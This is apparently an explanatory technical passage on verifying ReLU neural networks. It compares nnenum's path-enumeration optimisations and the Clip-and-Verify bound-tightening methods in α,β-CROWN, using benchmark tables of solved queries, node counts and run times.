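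nnenum follows a set of inputs through the network one neuron at a time. If a ReLU's input can be both positive and negative, nnenum splits the set in two, one part for each phase. Every set that reaches the output corresponds to a path, which is a combination of phases that some allowed input produces. nnenum then checks whether that set overlaps the unsafe outputs. It doesn't relax any neuron, so the sets are exact.

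At each neuron, nnenum only has to determine which phases are possible, and linear programs can do this exactly. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) tested a series of changes that reduce this work. None of them changes the set of paths in the search tree, so a change saves time only if it makes each node faster to process.

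Their baseline copies the set for each phase and solves a linear program to test whether the copy is empty. They then made these changes in order:

1. Compute the neuron's lower and upper bounds with two linear programs, without copying the set.
2. Keep one concrete point in each set. If the neuron's input is positive at that point, the active phase is possible, so only the lower bound needs a linear program.
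3. First bound the neuron with a zonotope, which is a linear image of a box. Its minimum and maximum are simple sums, and if they fix the phase, no linear program is necessary.
4. Bound all the neurons in a layer at once, so that later splits inherit any phases already fixed.
5. Shrink the zonotope's box after each split. One version solves two linear programs per input, using all the constraints so far. The other uses a formula and only the newest constraint.

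The experiment tested ACAS Xu properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, using a laptop and a ten-minute limit per query. The last two columns give the times for network 1-1.

| Configuration | Solved, of 180 | Seconds, property 1 | Seconds, property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 124 | timeout | 526 |
| Two bounds per neuron | 131 | 399 | 232 |
| Concrete point added | 147 | 166 | 116 |
| Zonotope added | 147 | 159 | 80 |
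| Whole layer at once | 152 | 129 | 58 |
| Box shrunk with linear programs | 157 | 65 | 103 |
| Box shrunk with one constraint | 166 | 50 | 58 |

Adding the zonotope made almost no difference on the hard property 1 queries. Fourteen finished both with and without it, taking a total of 5,743 seconds with it and 5,740 without. The zonotope at this stage does not include the constraints from earlier splits, so its bounds become too loose to fix many phases deep in the tree. Shrinking the box restores some of those constraints.

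Using linear programs to shrink the box halved the time for property 1 on network 1-1 but added 45 seconds for property 3. The version with a single constraint gives a looser box, but it was faster on both properties and solved nine more queries overall. The linear programs would take even longer on networks with more inputs than the five in ACAS Xu.

*Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) identifies linear programming as the bottleneck, but neither source reports how many linear programs each change avoided. Bak and colleagues also added each change on top of the previous ones, so the gain from each might differ in another order. Search order also had a large effect. Before any of these changes, switching from breadth-first to depth-first search raised the number of solved queries from 90 to 124, and all 34 additional queries were SAT.

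Exact enumeration can also be slow on properties that bounds prove easily. Property 1 is violated only if an output exceeds 1,500, and on network 1-1 that output is always below 1. nnenum took 10 seconds to enumerate the paths, even with 12 threads, while Neurify, a verifier that uses symbolic bounds, took 0.1 seconds. nnenum's developers later added bounds similar to DeepPoly's, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023).

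More precise bounds at each node can still save time on harder queries. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) compares ordinary zonotopes with constrained zonotopes, which also keep linear constraints. Ordinary zonotopes were slightly faster on LinearizeNN, but constrained ones were faster overall on ACAS Xu, where proofs take longer. Hybrid zonotopes, which require solving a MILP, proved barely more properties than constrained zonotopes on LinearizeNN and did worse on ACAS Xu because the MILPs became too large to solve within the time limit.

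### Constraints that the verifier already has

Clip-and-Verify, which Zhou and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN, shrinks the input box much as nnenum does. It gets its constraints from two places.

Input splitting divides the range of an input in two. Suppose the property is that the output f(x) is never negative. For each part of the input region, bound propagation gives a linear lower bound, f(x) ≥ a·x + c. The property holds wherever a·x + c ≥ 0, so the verifier only needs to search where a·x + c < 0.

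With ReLU splitting, each branch fixes a neuron's phase. If a branch requires a neuron's input z to be at most zero, any lower bound on z that is linear in the network's inputs must also be at most zero there. This gives a linear constraint on those inputs.

Relaxed clipping uses these constraints to shrink the input box. To find the new upper limit on one input, it sets every other input to the value that leaves it the most room, then solves the constraint for that input. This takes only simple arithmetic. The verifier then uses the smaller box to evaluate the linear bounds it has stored for the hidden neurons.

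For example, Zhou and colleagues use a network with x₁ in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1]. Its first ReLU has the input x₁ − 7x₂ + 6. In the inactive branch,

x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0.

Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ is at most 1. Since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ is at least 5/7. The upper bound on the second ReLU's input, 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, falls from 5 to about −2.7, so one split has fixed both neurons.

But the smaller box still includes points that violate the constraint, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5/7. Suppose the network had a third neuron with input

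w = x₁ − x₂ − 0.1.

Its upper bound on the smaller box is about 0.19, so it would remain unstable. Complete clipping uses the constraint directly for each neuron. Everywhere in the branch, x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 is at most zero, so subtracting any positive multiple of it from w can only raise the value. Subtracting it once gives

w ≤ 6x₂ − 6.1 ≤ −0.1,

which fixes the third neuron as inactive.

The best multiple is either zero or a value at which some input cancels out, here 1/7 for x₂ and 1 for x₁. Complete clipping sorts these values and finds the best, which takes time proportional to n log n for n inputs. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiple at a time. One pass may not find the tightest bound, but the bound it finds is always valid.

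### Batches of bounds instead of linear programs

Every neuron in every subproblem needs the same short calculation, so a GPU can do many of these calculations at once. A general LP solver first has to simplify each problem and find a starting point. Zhou and colleagues found that a single iteration of Gurobi's simplex method took almost as long as solving the problem completely.

One experiment compared complete clipping with Gurobi on ACAS Xu query 65, which involved about 30 million linear programs. Complete clipping took an average of 0.0028 seconds, with an average error of 0.00085 in the bounds. Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds, with an error of 0.0007. PDLP, a solver designed for very large linear programs, failed to return a valid bound 38% of the time when limited to 20 iterations.

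(The table describes these times as averages per call, while the text gives them per round of the search. They must be per round, because complete clipping finished the whole query in under seven seconds.)

The 880-fold difference comes partly from running many calculations in parallel on a GPU. A solver that runs on one processor core, as Marabou does by default, might gain much less.

### Results with input splitting

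The first section compared the two kinds of clipping on nn4sys and lsnc. The full experiment also included ACAS Xu and a baseline without clipping. "Relaxed" here also moves clipping from before the split to after it, so that both new boxes can use the parent's constraint. "Complete" uses both kinds of clipping. Times are totals over verified queries.

| Benchmark | Nodes, none | Nodes, relaxed | Nodes, complete | Seconds, none | Seconds, relaxed | Seconds, complete |
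|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142,293,985 | 66,412,652 | 5,334,421 | 115 | 98 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 | 2,557,715 | 1,533,068 | 281 | 150 | 169 |
| nn4sys | 4,440,252 | 2,300,894 | 2,141,288 | 1,581 | 1,166 | 2,846 |

Clipping hardly changed the number of verified queries. Each kind of clipping verified 139 queries on ACAS Xu, one more than the baseline, and the number stayed the same on the other two benchmarks.

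nn4sys is not the only benchmark where complete clipping reduced the number of nodes but took longer than relaxed clipping. On ACAS Xu, it removed 40% of the remaining nodes, but the total time rose by 12%. The average time per node rose from 59 to 110 microseconds, so the tree had to shrink to 53% of its size to break even. It shrank to only 60%.

This is easier to understand from the results for individual queries than from the average. Zhou and colleagues report results for two hard ACAS Xu queries separately and give averages for the rest.

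| Query | Nodes, none | Nodes, relaxed | Nodes, complete | Seconds, none | Seconds, relaxed | Seconds, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | – | 1,416,479 | 531,381 | timeout | 7.65 | 6.90 |
| 73 | 5,474,527 | 229,755 | 112,431 | 19.19 | 2.64 | 3.57 |
| Others, average | 12,615 | 6,468 | 6,350 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Complete clipping saved time on query 65, where it cut the tree to 38% of its size and the break-even ratio was 42%. On query 73, it cut the tree to 49%, but needed to reach 36% to break even. On the easy queries, it barely changed the number of nodes and added about 0.07 seconds per query. Over about 137 easy queries, this added nearly ten seconds, which accounts for most of the slowdown.

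These results also suggest that clipping saved much less time on ACAS Xu than the totals imply. If there were 137 easy queries, they and query 73 would have taken about 160 seconds without clipping and about 143 with relaxed clipping, a reduction of only 10%, nearly all of it on query 73. The baseline total is 281 seconds, but it may come from different hardware, because Zhou and colleagues mark it with a symbol that they use elsewhere for results from the 2024 competition. The baseline times for lsnc and nn4sys have the same symbol, so the savings there are also uncertain. A difference in hardware wouldn't affect the comparison between relaxed and complete clipping.

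The gains were larger on control tasks that take days to verify. On Quadrotor-2D, a flying robot task, α,β-CROWN without clipping ran out of time after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.63 billion nodes, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours with 1.11 billion. The average time per node was even slightly lower with complete clipping, but the paper contains no explanation for this. On a version with a larger input region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

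### Results with ReLU splitting

ReLU splitting is more common for image networks, which have too many inputs to split one at a time. Zhou and colleagues say that existing verifiers that split ReLUs compute the hidden-layer bounds once at the root and then update only the output bounds. Recomputing every bound would take too long. In their example, a network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, recomputing takes ten seconds per subproblem, while evaluating the stored linear bounds on a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

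The baseline in these experiments therefore does little or no tightening of hidden neurons after the root. Marabou already runs DeepPoly at every node by default, so clipping could add less to Marabou.

The table compares β-CROWN, the bounding method used in α,β-CROWN's search, with and without clipping on five benchmarks. Node counts and times are averages over verified queries. The runs with clipping used both kinds of clipping, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of relaxed clipping alone.

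| Benchmark | Verified, without | Verified, with | Nodes, without | Nodes, with | Seconds, without | Seconds, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 66.7% | 73.3% | 30,950 | 20,191 | 29.39 | 28.15 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 83.3% | 86.1% | 2,106 | 478 | 9.17 | 6.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 63.0% | 1,536 | 153 | 8.15 | 6.59 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5% | 70.0% | 831 | 188 | 8.65 | 9.48 |
| Vision transformer | 59.0% | 61.0% | 150 | 85 | 22.04 | 10.81 |

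Clipping increased the number of verified queries on all five benchmarks. On TinyImageNet, the average number of nodes fell by 77% while the average time rose by 10%. Clipping may not have slowed the verifier, because the five additional queries it verified would account for the entire increase if they took about 32 seconds each.

The effect on time is easier to judge when the number of verified queries stays the same, as it did in 11 comparisons on smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Some of these comparisons used GCP-CROWN or BICCOS, which add cutting planes (extra constraints that tighten the relaxation), instead of β-CROWN alone. Clipping reduced the average number of nodes in all 11 and the average time in 10. The table shows four of the comparisons, all on CIFAR-10 networks.

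| Network and method | Nodes, without | Nodes, with | Seconds, without | Seconds, with | Break-even node ratio | Actual node ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN | 12,621 | 1,037 | 5.26 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| CNN-A-Adv-4, β-CROWN | 2,066 | 299 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4, β-CROWN | 482 | 150 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| CNN-A-Mix, GCP-CROWN | 17,610 | 9,836 | 10.49 | 10.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

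Total time fell in every comparison except the one in the last row. There, clipping removed 44% of the nodes, but the time per node rose by 80%, so the total time was almost unchanged. On CNN-A-Adv, the time per node tripled, but clipping removed 92% of the nodes, so the total time still fell by almost three-quarters.

Clipping also helped when the verifier already used BICCOS cutting planes, raising the number of verified queries from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100 and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet.

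### How many neurons to tighten

Complete clipping can be limited to some of the unstable neurons. Zhou and colleagues rank the neurons in each layer with a score from a branching heuristic, like the global score in the last section, and tighten only the highest-scoring ones. The table shows the results for β-CROWN on CNN-A-Mix as they increased the number of neurons tightened.

| Neurons tightened per layer | Verified | Average nodes | Average seconds |
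|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 |
| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 |

Raising the limit from 20 neurons to 50 removed only 2% of the nodes and increased the average time by 14%. Tightening every neuron removed more than half of the remaining nodes but almost doubled the time and left one query unsolved. (The text says that 20 or 50 neurons reduced the time by up to 19%, but the table shows no reduction.)

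On TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100, tightening all the neurons instead of 20 per layer reduced the number of nodes by 19% but increased the time by 50%. Using the score to choose the 20 neurons per layer, instead of choosing them at random, reduced the average time on TinyImageNet from 18.1 seconds to 15.1.

The opposite happened on lsnc, where the verifier splits inputs. The total time fell at every step as the verifier tightened a larger proportion of neurons, from 13.4 seconds with none tightened to 7.7 with all. The number of inputs may explain much of this difference. Complete clipping sorts one value per input for each bound, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 inputs, while the networks suited to input splitting have only a few.

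*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) approximates the set of inputs that lead to a given output, which also involves repeated splitting. In its experiments on image networks, tightening the hidden-layer bounds again had only a minor effect on the quality of the approximation over time, because the added computation offset part of the gain. This was especially true for convolutional networks, and the paper suggests that switching the tightening off might be better for larger ones.
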